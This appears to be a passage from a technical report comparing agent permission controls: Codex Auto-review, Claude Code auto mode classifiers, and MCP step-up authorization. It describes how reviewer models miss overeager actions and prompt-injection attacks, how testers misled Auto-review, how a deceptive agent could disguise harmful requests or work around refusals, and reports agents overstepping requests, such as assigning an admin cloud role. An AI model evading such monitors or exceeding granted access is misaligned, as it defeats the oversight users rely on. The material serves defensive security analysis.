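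Wang and colleagues argue that people remain necessary because some information exists only in the user's head. If a user asks an agent to "fix this bug", the agent can't tell from the request whether it may change a shared database. Even a more capable model couldn't know a limit that the user never stated. They also point out that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model that reviews it.

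Their third argument has held up less well. In April 2026, they took the widespread use of human controls as evidence that companies had found people more reliable than automated judgement. Anthropic has since made a classifier the default reviewer. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but no person reviews the actions the classifier allows.

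Wang and colleagues agree that current prompts work badly but propose improving them instead of removing them. They cite the precedent of browser security warnings, which many people used to ignore. Designers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and more people then heeded them.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that applies this idea to agents. The agent can read files and edit the user's project folders without asking. The user must confirm every computing job the agent submits and every write elsewhere in the home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. This limits the prompts to actions with larger consequences, but the paper doesn't report whether users read them more carefully.

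Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It concedes in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Restarting a production service could count as a high-stakes change, so an engineer might reasonably want to approve the maintenance agent's command personally. But if the agent asked at 3 a.m., the restart would be delayed until somebody answered the prompt.

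## Asking a second model: Codex Auto-review and Claude Code auto mode

A second model can approve or deny an agent's requests when no person is available. Codex and Claude Code both offer this, but they send different actions for review. Codex's Auto-review mainly covers requests to go beyond the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, and its classifier reviews most shell commands and network requests.

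### How Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox

Codex attaches a sandbox setting to each shell command it proposes. *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics*, a March 2026 change to Codex's source code, documents three settings.

| Setting | What it means for the command |
|---|---|
| `UseDefault` | It runs in the current sandbox |
| `RequireEscalated` | Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox |
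| `WithAdditionalPermissions` | Codex asks to keep it in the sandbox but add permissions for this command only |

Suppose Codex needs to run a command that saves a report in a folder outside its workspace. If it runs the command outside the sandbox, the command can also change other files and use the network. An additional permission lets the command write to that one folder while the other sandbox limits still apply. Hurd gives the example of writing to a specific folder in *Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions*, which adds this option.

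The approver also needs to know which permissions come with the command. Chen's *add experimental additionalPermissions to v2 command execution approval requests* therefore adds them to the request that Codex sends to connected apps.

Both kinds of request lead to an action approval. The extra access applies to one command, and the next starts in the ordinary sandbox. Codex can't make either request under the approval policy `never`.

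### Why an approval must carry the sandbox limits

Until February 2026, an approval could make Codex rerun a command but couldn't include the sandbox configuration that should still apply, so it didn't settle which limits applied to the second run. Bolin explains this in *include sandbox config with escalation request*.

The problem affected scripts in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. On one of the code paths Codex used to run these scripts, a script that declared no permissions could run without any sandbox. A script that declared limited permissions could lose those limits when Codex reran it or reused an approval saved for the session. For example, a person might approve a script that should write to only one folder, and it could then run with access to the rest of the disk.

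Bolin changed the protocol so that an approval can include the sandbox configuration. Codex now distinguishes between running a command without a sandbox, running it in the current sandbox, and running it with a specific set of permissions. Previously, an empty value could stand for more than one of these. A skill script with no declared permissions runs in the current sandbox, and one with declared permissions runs with exactly those permissions, even when Codex reuses an earlier approval.

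A careful reviewer couldn't have prevented this problem, because the limits disappeared after the decision. That applies equally to a person and a model.

### How Auto-review handles a request

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process.

1. Codex works in the `read-only` or `workspace-write` sandbox. Actions that the sandbox already allows run without review.
2. Codex requests approval for an action that needs more access, such as a blocked network request or an edit outside the writable folders. Some calls to MCP tools also need approval.
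3. Codex sends the request to the reviewer, a separate Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run.
4. The reviewer approves or refuses the action and gives a reason.
5. If the reviewer approves, Codex runs the action. Otherwise, Codex must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user.

The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to find missing information, but rarely does.

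*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. The reviewer may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. The paper argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

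After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to try to get the same result through a workaround. It interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews of that turn.

The user can override a refusal for one retry of that exact action with the command `/approve`. The retry still goes to the reviewer, along with a record of the user's approval. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. A company can write its own policy, which takes precedence over a user's.

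### What happened to 10,000 actions

In April 2026, OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 actions that needed review would have interrupted someone, but with Auto-review only 3 did. This 240-fold reduction is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report overall. The sandbox had already made review unnecessary for almost 93% of all actions.

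OpenAI doesn't say whether the seven actions refused in the snapshot were dangerous, or whether the reviewer should have refused any of the 713 it approved. In a separate test on internal traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven out of 720 requests that users would have approved, so all seven refusals in the snapshot could have been unnecessary.

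Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI tested safety mainly on synthetic cases. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer refuses.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, three categories of attack | 99.3% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench [Hard] | 96.1% |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. Auto-review missed about one in ten of these cases.

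The higher scores need qualification. The 99.3% figure excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer gets credit for a run if it would refuse any action in it, even if it would approve others.

OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect a system like this to provide a firm guarantee, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

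### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules first. If none of them applies, it normally allows reads and edits to files in the working folder. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules while auto mode is on, such as those that allow every shell command, any Python program or any script run through a package manager. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

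The broad rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. So if someone who has saved the rule `python:*` switches to Manual mode to get more control, Python commands run without a prompt or a classifier check.

Anthropic publishes a long list of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to who can access a cloud account. The user can clear many of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to be specific and normally covers one action. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let Claude overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

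A user can also forbid an action in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But Claude Code doesn't save this instruction as a rule, and the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm limit.

Some actions never get automatic approval in auto mode:

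- Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending private code or secrets to an outside service. Users who really want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.
- Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also excludes actions that match an ask rule, tools that require an answer from the user, and commands that delete critical folders.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Users can't change these thresholds. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

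When an unattended run had nobody to prompt, the March 2026 version ended it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working.

### What the reviewers receive

Claude Code's classifier receives less of the session than Codex's reviewer does. It gets the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls, apart from read-only lookups. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain an injected instruction. A separate check scans those results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

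The missing information can make some decisions harder. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and Claude proposes cancelling job `abc123`. The classifier can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a list of jobs or made it up. Codex's reviewer could receive the list, but it could also receive any malicious text the list contains.

Anthropic tested other versions before settling on this one. Adding Claude's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. It caught the most when given only the tool calls, but then it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. These results support Anthropic's choice for its own classifier, but OpenAI uses a different model and policy, so they don't show that OpenAI chose wrongly.

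### The request for read-only billing access

One case from inside Anthropic shows why a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for. A user asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, but Claude chose a cloud role that would have given full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch.

A fixed rule that blocked all role assignments would also have blocked the billing access the user wanted, and one that allowed them all would have allowed the administrator role. An operator could have listed the permitted roles in advance, but only by anticipating the request. The classifier could instead compare the role with the user's words.

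The error could also have outlasted the session, because an unnoticed administrator role stays in place and somebody could use it months later. A mistaken file edit, by contrast, is often easy to undo.

Anthropic presents this as one of three incidents that auto mode prevented. Because it was selected as a success, it shows that the classifier can catch this kind of error but not how reliably.

### Error rates in March 2026

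Anthropic's engineering article from March 2026 gives error rates for an earlier version of auto mode, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage of its classifier made a quick yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, a second stage reasoned about the action before deciding.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overeager actions allowed (52 cases) | Synthetic data theft allowed (1,000 cases) |
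|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because auto mode is supposed to avoid interruptions.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases are still useful because they came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

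In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no solution that was worth its side effects.

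*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a business software company and Anthropic customer, included a block. Most of these blocks could be false alarms, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Anthropic takes Gusto's figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, and one of Gusto's engineers says the blocks he saw were justified.

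### Evidence from later versions

In August 2026, alongside the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic published three other kinds of evidence about later versions of auto mode.

**Flagged sessions.** Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

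This is evidence from real work, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was optional, and users may have kept manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does more damage. But auto mode sessions may also have been longer, giving more chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would look smaller.

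Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in the UK, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never received.

Of these new attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement seems real, because it carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The 7% figure is probably a little low, since it includes the attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier. But Apollo designed all the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

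Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| With auto mode or Auto-review | 0% | 5.83% |
| With permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average | 19.03% |

The main difference between the products seems to come from the agents, not their reviewers. The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, which left the classifier little to catch. Auto-review had many more attacks to catch, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often with it than with full access. The result is therefore weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

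The test also used Codex v0.144.5, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review the week before the results came out. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the comparison leaves out protections in each company's browser extension. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't in the comparison.

### Where the two products stand now

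Auto mode became the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026. In September, Manual mode was still the default for Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

By late November, Claude Code's wider rollout had reached the remaining plans. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.283 and later start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider. Sessions still start in Manual mode if they are non-interactive, if the model doesn't support auto mode, or if the organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

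OpenAI has been more cautious about making Auto-review the default. In September 2026, it still recommended asking the user for approval for most tasks, and desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in settings. Inside OpenAI, Auto-review mode already accounted for most tokens used in the Codex desktop app in April.

OpenAI has also changed Auto-review since publishing its April figures. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update on 5 August introduced safer review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. The reviewer model may have changed too. It was GPT-5.4 Thinking in April, and *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.4 for deprecation on 31 August for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT account. The 90.3% recall may therefore no longer apply to the current reviewer.

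### Is a reviewer without guarantees good enough?

Both products rely on one model to judge another, and Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker might exploit this. Trajectory Labs found that 42 of 720 attacks on Codex succeeded with Auto-review turned on, which makes this a practical concern.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an agent will get an overeager action past the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 90.3% of such actions, and an agent tries three different ways of doing something it shouldn't. If the reviewer's errors were independent, at least one attempt would get through about 26% of the time. In practice, the errors are probably related, and the instruction not to seek a workaround should help. Still, the calculation shows why both products limit the number of refusals.

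Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces, and many users had already given up most of their protection. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. For these people, a reviewer that misses one dangerous action in ten is a large improvement. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests the same is true for developers who approve long runs of prompts by habit.

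The case is weaker for someone who checks every action carefully, and weaker still where a fixed limit would be enough. An agent running under `never` can't leave its sandbox however persuasive its request is, but Auto-review might let it out. An operator who doesn't need the agent to leave the sandbox therefore gives up a firm limit for no benefit by using Auto-review.

Most operators will probably want both: a sandbox, deny rules and narrow tokens to prevent damage they couldn't undo, and a second model to decide the less serious cases. One Gusto engineer already does something similar, using auto mode for most tasks but checking each tool call himself when Claude is working on production infrastructure.

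The classifier might well block a restart by the maintenance agent as a change to shared infrastructure, unless the operator's instructions specifically allowed it. Even with the classifier's approval, the agent would need a wider token.

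## Requesting a wider token: step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol

An agent can get a wider token through step-up authorization. When a service refuses a call because the token lacks a required scope, the program that made the call requests a token with more scopes, usually with the user's consent.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a procedure for requesting a token with wider permissions, called step-up authorization. The current version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries recently passed 400 million.

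The procedure is for servers that an agent reaches over the web. Local servers, which read their credentials when they start, don't use it. Even for remote servers, authorization is optional.

### The four parties

Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is based on OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 MCP specification, assigns the OAuth roles as follows.

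| Party | Role | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Consents to the access | The on-call engineer |
| Client | Connects to the MCP server and presents the token | Part of the program that runs the agent |
| MCP server | Offers tools and checks the token on every request | The server with the status and restart tools |
| Authorization server | Deals with the user and issues tokens | The company's login system |

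Real deployments are often more complicated. One client may use several MCP servers, each with its own authorization server, and those servers may depend on other APIs and databases (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

Each token works with only one MCP server. The client names the server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The server must not pass the client's token on to another service. If the restart tool calls a cloud provider's API, the MCP server needs a separate token for that API. The restart can therefore fail even after a successful step-up if the server's own token is too narrow.

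### One request, step by step

Suppose the maintenance agent connects to a remote MCP server with a token that has only the scope `status:read`. The service hangs, and the model calls the restart tool.

1. The client sends the call with its current token.
2. The server finds that the token lacks `service:restart` and refuses the call.
3. The client reads the refusal and combines the missing scope with the scopes it requested earlier.
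4. The client opens a browser at the authorization server, where the engineer logs in if necessary and consents.
5. The authorization server sends the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a new token.
6. The client repeats the original call with the new token.

Adapted to this example, the refusal in step 2 looks like this:

```
403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
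    scope="service:restart",
    resource_metadata="(address of the metadata document)",
    error_description="Restart permission required"
```

| Part of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `403 Forbidden` | The token is valid but doesn't allow this request. For a missing or expired token, the status is `401` |
| `WWW-Authenticate: Bearer` | The server accepts bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them |
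| `error` | The reason for the refusal, in a form the client can act on |
| `scope` | The minimum scopes for this operation |
| `resource_metadata` | Where to find the document that identifies the authorization server |
| `error_description` | An optional explanation for people |

The client can't skip the consent step by refreshing its token. A refresh token lets a client replace an expired access token without asking the user again, but the replacement can't have scopes that nobody granted.

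If an operation needs several new scopes, the server should list them all in one refusal. Otherwise, the user would have to approve each missing scope separately in the browser.

The scopes in this procedure come from the server's refusal, not from the model, and the authorization server decides whether to grant them. An injected instruction could make the agent attempt a restart, and so cause a consent request, but it couldn't approve the request.

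However, step-up authorization produces a grant, not an action approval. The engineer consents to `service:restart`, which covers every restart the server allows under that scope, and the consent screen may not mention the restart that prompted the request. The engineer may not even see a consent screen, because the specification lets the authorization server decide whether to involve the user.

### WunderGraph's loop

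Until July 2026, the specification was unclear about what a client should do with its old scopes during a step-up. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how this caused an endless series of login windows at WunderGraph, which makes API management software.

WunderGraph's product Cosmo can turn a company's API operations into MCP tools, and each tool can require its own scopes. In the test, `get_employees`, which lists employees, required `employees:read`, and `update_employee_mood`, which changes an employee's recorded mood, required `employees:write`. Soormally connected to the server with an example client from MCP's official TypeScript library.

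The client started with `employees:read` and read the list. When it tried to update a mood, the browser kept opening for a new authorization.

| Scope on the token | What the next request needs | Scope in the refusal | What the client requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `employees:read` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` |
| `employees:write` | `employees:read` | `employees:read` | `employees:read` |
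| `employees:read` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` | `employees:write` |

Soormally traced the problem to one assignment in the library's code. When the server refused a request, the client overwrote its list of scopes with the new one instead of adding to the list. Each new token therefore covered the request that had just been refused but lacked the earlier scopes, which caused the next refusal.

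The server and client each followed a plausible reading of the rules. The server listed only the scopes the operation needed, as the underlying OAuth standard for bearer tokens recommends. The client treated that list as complete, which would have worked if the server had also included the scopes the client already held.

### Who should keep track of the old scopes

The earlier specification, from November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), made the server responsible for most of this. It recommended that a refusal list the relevant existing scopes along with the new ones, so that the client wouldn't lose the scopes it already had. In its example, a client that needs permission to write files receives the list `files:read files:write user:profile`. The July 2026 version of the example lists only `files:write`.

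Soormally objected to the earlier approach because it changed the meaning of the `scope` field. A list meant to describe one operation would partly describe what the client had done before. He also argued that servers with no record of their clients couldn't easily supply the old scopes.

The second argument is weaker than the first because a server often has to read the token's scopes anyway to decide whether they are sufficient. WunderGraph itself added a setting, off by default, that makes its server combine the token's existing scopes with the missing ones for clients that overwrite their scope lists.

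Soormally proposed three changes to the specification: servers should list only the scopes the operation needs, clients should add those scopes to the ones they already have, and the text should state that clients may request scopes beyond the server's list. The July 2026 specification includes all three changes, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as a clarification of how scopes accumulate. The same release removed protocol-level sessions so that any copy of a server can handle any request. This also makes the client a more natural place to keep the list of accumulated scopes.

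Under the new rule, the client requests its earlier scopes along with the newly required ones. In WunderGraph's test, the client would request `employees:read employees:write` after the first refusal. If the authorization server granted both scopes, both tools would work.

The same reasoning applies to any number of tools. If a server uses ten scopes and the authorization server grants every scope the client requests, each successful step-up adds at least one scope, so there can be at most ten step-ups. If the client instead replaces its old scopes each time, the total may never increase, and the client can keep losing and re-requesting the same scopes indefinitely.

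But the authorization server may grant fewer scopes than the client requests. If it does, the union rule can't prevent another refusal, so the client needs a limit on retries.

One part of the specification mentions keeping scopes that were previously *granted*, while the step-by-step procedure uses scopes that the client previously *requested*. If a client follows the procedure literally, a scope that the engineer declined in the morning could reappear on the consent screen in the afternoon, when the agent needs something else. A client could avoid this by tracking which requests succeeded.

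### The token only grows

Under the union rule, the client keeps the permissions it still needs, but also those it no longer needs. The table shows six successive tool calls by the maintenance agent, with invented scope names and on the assumption that the user consents to each request.

| Tool call | Scope it needs | New consent? | Scopes on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the service | `status:read` | No | `status:read` |
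| Read the logs | `logs:read` | Yes | `status:read logs:read` |
| Restart the service | `service:restart` | Yes | `status:read logs:read service:restart` |
| Check the service again | `status:read` | No | `status:read logs:read service:restart` |
| Change a timeout setting | `config:write` | Yes | `status:read logs:read service:restart config:write` |
| Read the logs again | `logs:read` | No | `status:read logs:read service:restart config:write` |

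The first and last tool calls only read information. But for the last one, the agent presents a token that also allows it to restart the service and change its configuration.

If an attacker has planted an instruction in the logs and the agent follows it the first time it reads them, the server refuses any attempt to change the configuration, and somebody may see a consent screen. If the agent follows it the last time it reads them, the token already has the required scope, so the server allows the change without requesting consent.

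The risk also grows with time, because the client may keep `service:restart` for hours after a restart that took a minute.

This is another form of the scope creep that Wang and colleagues found in products with "always allow" buttons, but here it results from the specification's own recommendation. It can happen even if the user considers each request carefully, because the user decides whether to add a scope but is never asked later whether to keep it.

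There is a reasonable case for keeping the scopes. Tabata notes that an agent's work can take a long time, involve several systems and require more privileges as it learns more. An agent that lost `logs:read` every time it restarted something would need a person's consent repeatedly. In the table, dropping each extra scope after use would require only one more consent, for the last tool call, but an agent that alternated between reading and restarting fifty times would require many more from its operator.

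### Can a client give scopes back?

The July 2026 specification has no step for giving scopes back. A draft on the Model Context Protocol website in late October also lacked one and had the same union rule.

Under the older approach, a server could crudely remove an irrelevant scope by leaving it out of its refusal, because a client that overwrote its list would lose that scope. Under the new rule, the client keeps the scope even if the server leaves it out.

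An operator can still reduce an agent's access, but each method has a drawback:

- The client can discard its tokens and authorize again with the original small set of scopes. The user may then have to consent to the extra scopes again the next time the agent needs them.
- OAuth lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it refreshes a token. But the refresh token keeps its full scope, so the client can later get the wider access back without anyone's consent.
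- An administrator can revoke the grant at the authorization server, if it supports this. That also interrupts any other work that depends on the same grant.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the damage if one leaks. But when an access token expires, a client with a refresh token can get another with the same scopes. The extra permission therefore lasts until the refresh token expires, somebody revokes it, or the client discards it. The permission also doesn't end automatically when the agent finishes its work, because MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions.

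A client could also keep several tokens and use the narrowest one that works for each call. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) discusses this for logins of different strengths and notes that clients will need similar methods for tokens with different scopes. The maintenance agent would then present a reading token to read logs and a restart token only to restart the service.

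Separate tokens would reduce the damage if one leaked from a server's records. They would offer little protection against prompt injection, because the client would select the restart token whenever the model called the restart tool. To stop a misled agent, something outside the model has to delete the restart token or refuse to use it.

### Small initial scopes and retry limits

The Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices* focuses on limiting the initial token's permissions. It recommends that a client start with scopes for low-risk tasks, such as discovering tools and reading basic information. The client can request more scopes when the agent first attempts a privileged operation.

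The guidance illustrates the risk of granting broad access from the start with a stolen token that carries `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`, where an asterisk stands for every action. The thief can immediately use unrelated tools. Revoking the token also stops all the agent's legitimate work. The server's records show the same broad scope for every action, which makes it harder to tell what the user intended.

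A token that gains scopes over a long session can end up nearly as broad as one granted every scope at the start. It is still safer, because it contains only scopes that some operation required, and someone who stole it early in the session would get fewer of them.

Server settings can defeat the advice to start with few scopes. When a client first connects, the server should specify which scopes to request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope in a published list, `scopes_supported`, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. If an operator publishes every scope there and leaves the scopes out of the server's first message, the client will request them all at the start.

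Servers may also request more scopes than the current operation needs. The security guidance recommends including related scopes that people often use together, which reduces the number of consent screens. It also permits scopes that the client may need soon, but lists bundling unrelated privileges as a mistake. If the server predicts wrongly, the client still keeps the unused scope under the union rule.

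If refusals continue after a new authorization, the specification recommends that the client retry only a few times (it gives no exact number) and then treat the failure as permanent. Clients should also record their attempts for each combination of resource and operation, and remember recent refusals so that they don't keep requesting a scope that someone has denied.

The November 2025 specification already recommended retry limits. A limit would have stopped WunderGraph's endless login windows, but it wouldn't have made both tools work together.

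Some authorization servers let a broad scope such as `admin` include narrower ones such as `read`. The MCP server must take this into account. If it checks only for the name `read`, it could reject a token that has `admin` and start an unnecessary step-up.

### Why a sufficient token doesn't show that a person is present

Step-up authorization starts only when a scope is missing. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post from a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent calling the tool `delete_production_database` three hours after the user granted the necessary scope, `admin:write`. Under MCP's authorization rules, the token is sufficient, so the call can proceed even if the user has gone home.

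A different OAuth standard, RFC 9470, deals with this problem through step-up *authentication*, which lets a server require a more recent or stronger login before it accepts a request.

| | Step-up authorization in MCP | Step-up authentication in RFC 9470 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The token lacks a scope | The login behind the token is too old or too weak |
| Status | `403` | `401` |
| Error | `insufficient_scope` | `insufficient_user_authentication` |
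| Details in the refusal | `scope` | `max_age`, `acr_values` or both |
| Result | A token with more scopes | A token from a login that meets the requirement |

`max_age` is the longest acceptable time, in seconds, since the user last responded to a login prompt. A server could use `max_age="300"` to require a login within the past five minutes. `acr_values` lists acceptable kinds of login, such as one that uses a physical security key.

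The server can check these requirements because the new token, or the authorization server's record of it, includes the time and type of the login. Refreshing the token doesn't change the login time, so an agent may have received its current access token a minute ago even though its user last logged in nine hours ago.

Bertocci and Campbell also anticipated a loop like WunderGraph's. If the user can't log in the required way, the authorization server should return an error instead of another token that the service will reject.

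A client can cause problems by confusing the two procedures. If a server refuses a deletion because nobody has logged in recently, and the client responds by requesting more scopes, the agent could gain permissions when the user may not be watching.

MCP hasn't adopted RFC 9470. The standards listed in the July 2026 specification don't include it, and the specification's authorization rules don't define `max_age` or `acr_values`. WorkOS has a commercial interest in this gap, since its post pointing it out also recommends its own product for filling it, but it regards the omission as a defensible decision to keep MCP's authorization simple.

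MCP lets a server ask the user a question during a tool call, which the specification calls elicitation. In one official example, the server replies to a call with the question "Delete 3 files?", and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. A server can use this to get approval for an action, even when the token already has the right scope. But the server can't learn from the answer when the user last logged in.

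A server can also send the user to a web page to confirm. It must then check that the person who opens the page is the one the agent works for, because an attacker could start the process and send the link to somebody else. WorkOS recommends that the approval also require a fresh login, apply to one exact operation and its inputs, and work only once. A company has to build most of this itself. Confirmation with a passkey, covered in a later section on brokers, is one way to meet the fresh login requirement.

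A fresh login alone wouldn't be enough, because it shows that someone logged in recently but not that they know the agent is about to delete a database.

### When no user is available

The maintenance agent's client can open a browser window at 3 a.m. to request authorization, but the engineer is asleep and won't see it. A refresh token might maintain the agent's read access overnight, but it can't add permission to restart the service.

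Under the specification, a client acting for a user should attempt the step-up. A client acting on its own behalf, with its own credentials, may attempt it or give up immediately. If it tries, the authorization server has to use rules the operator wrote beforehand to decide whether to grant the request.

Such a rule would let the agent get the service running again without waking anyone. But if it grants `service:restart` whenever the agent asks, it provides little protection against a misled agent. If an injected instruction led the agent to attempt a restart, the server would refuse, and the client would then automatically obtain the missing scope. The smaller initial token would still limit the damage if it leaked before the step-up.

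A more useful rule would depend on facts the agent can't easily change, such as whether an independent monitor also reports that the service has stopped responding. MCP doesn't define rules like this. The refusal identifies the missing scopes but has no standard field for the agent's task or why it needs them, so the authorization server would have to get that information some other way.

### Clients that don't support the flow

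The procedure also fails if the client can't handle the refusal. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 23 February 2026) reports this problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a tool call needed a scope that the user hadn't granted, Cursor displayed an error but offered no way to consent during the session, so the user had to log out completely and authorize again.

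The refusal message the user posted had the status `403`, the error `insufficient_scope` and the missing scope `product_write`, which appears to be what the client needed. This account comes from one user running version 2.4.21 on a Mac, who said Cursor was otherwise still usable.

A Cursor staff member replied that the request sounded reasonable but that they had trouble finding an MCP server to test it with, which may explain why the feature is missing. The servers they used all gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. If that is common, which one employee's experience can't establish, many agents are never refused for lack of scope because they have all of the user's access from the start.

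It isn't clear whether Cursor has fixed the problem. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Cursor* lists several later changes to how Cursor handles logins, including the removal of old tokens when a user authorizes again. It also lists a February change that makes Cursor's command-line agent authorize again when its credentials expire during a session, but an expired credential is a different problem from a valid token with too few scopes. A later thread on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud Agents bug in OAuth scope handling*, still cites the February report and adds that Cursor's cloud agents requested no scopes when they first connected, even though the server had published a list.

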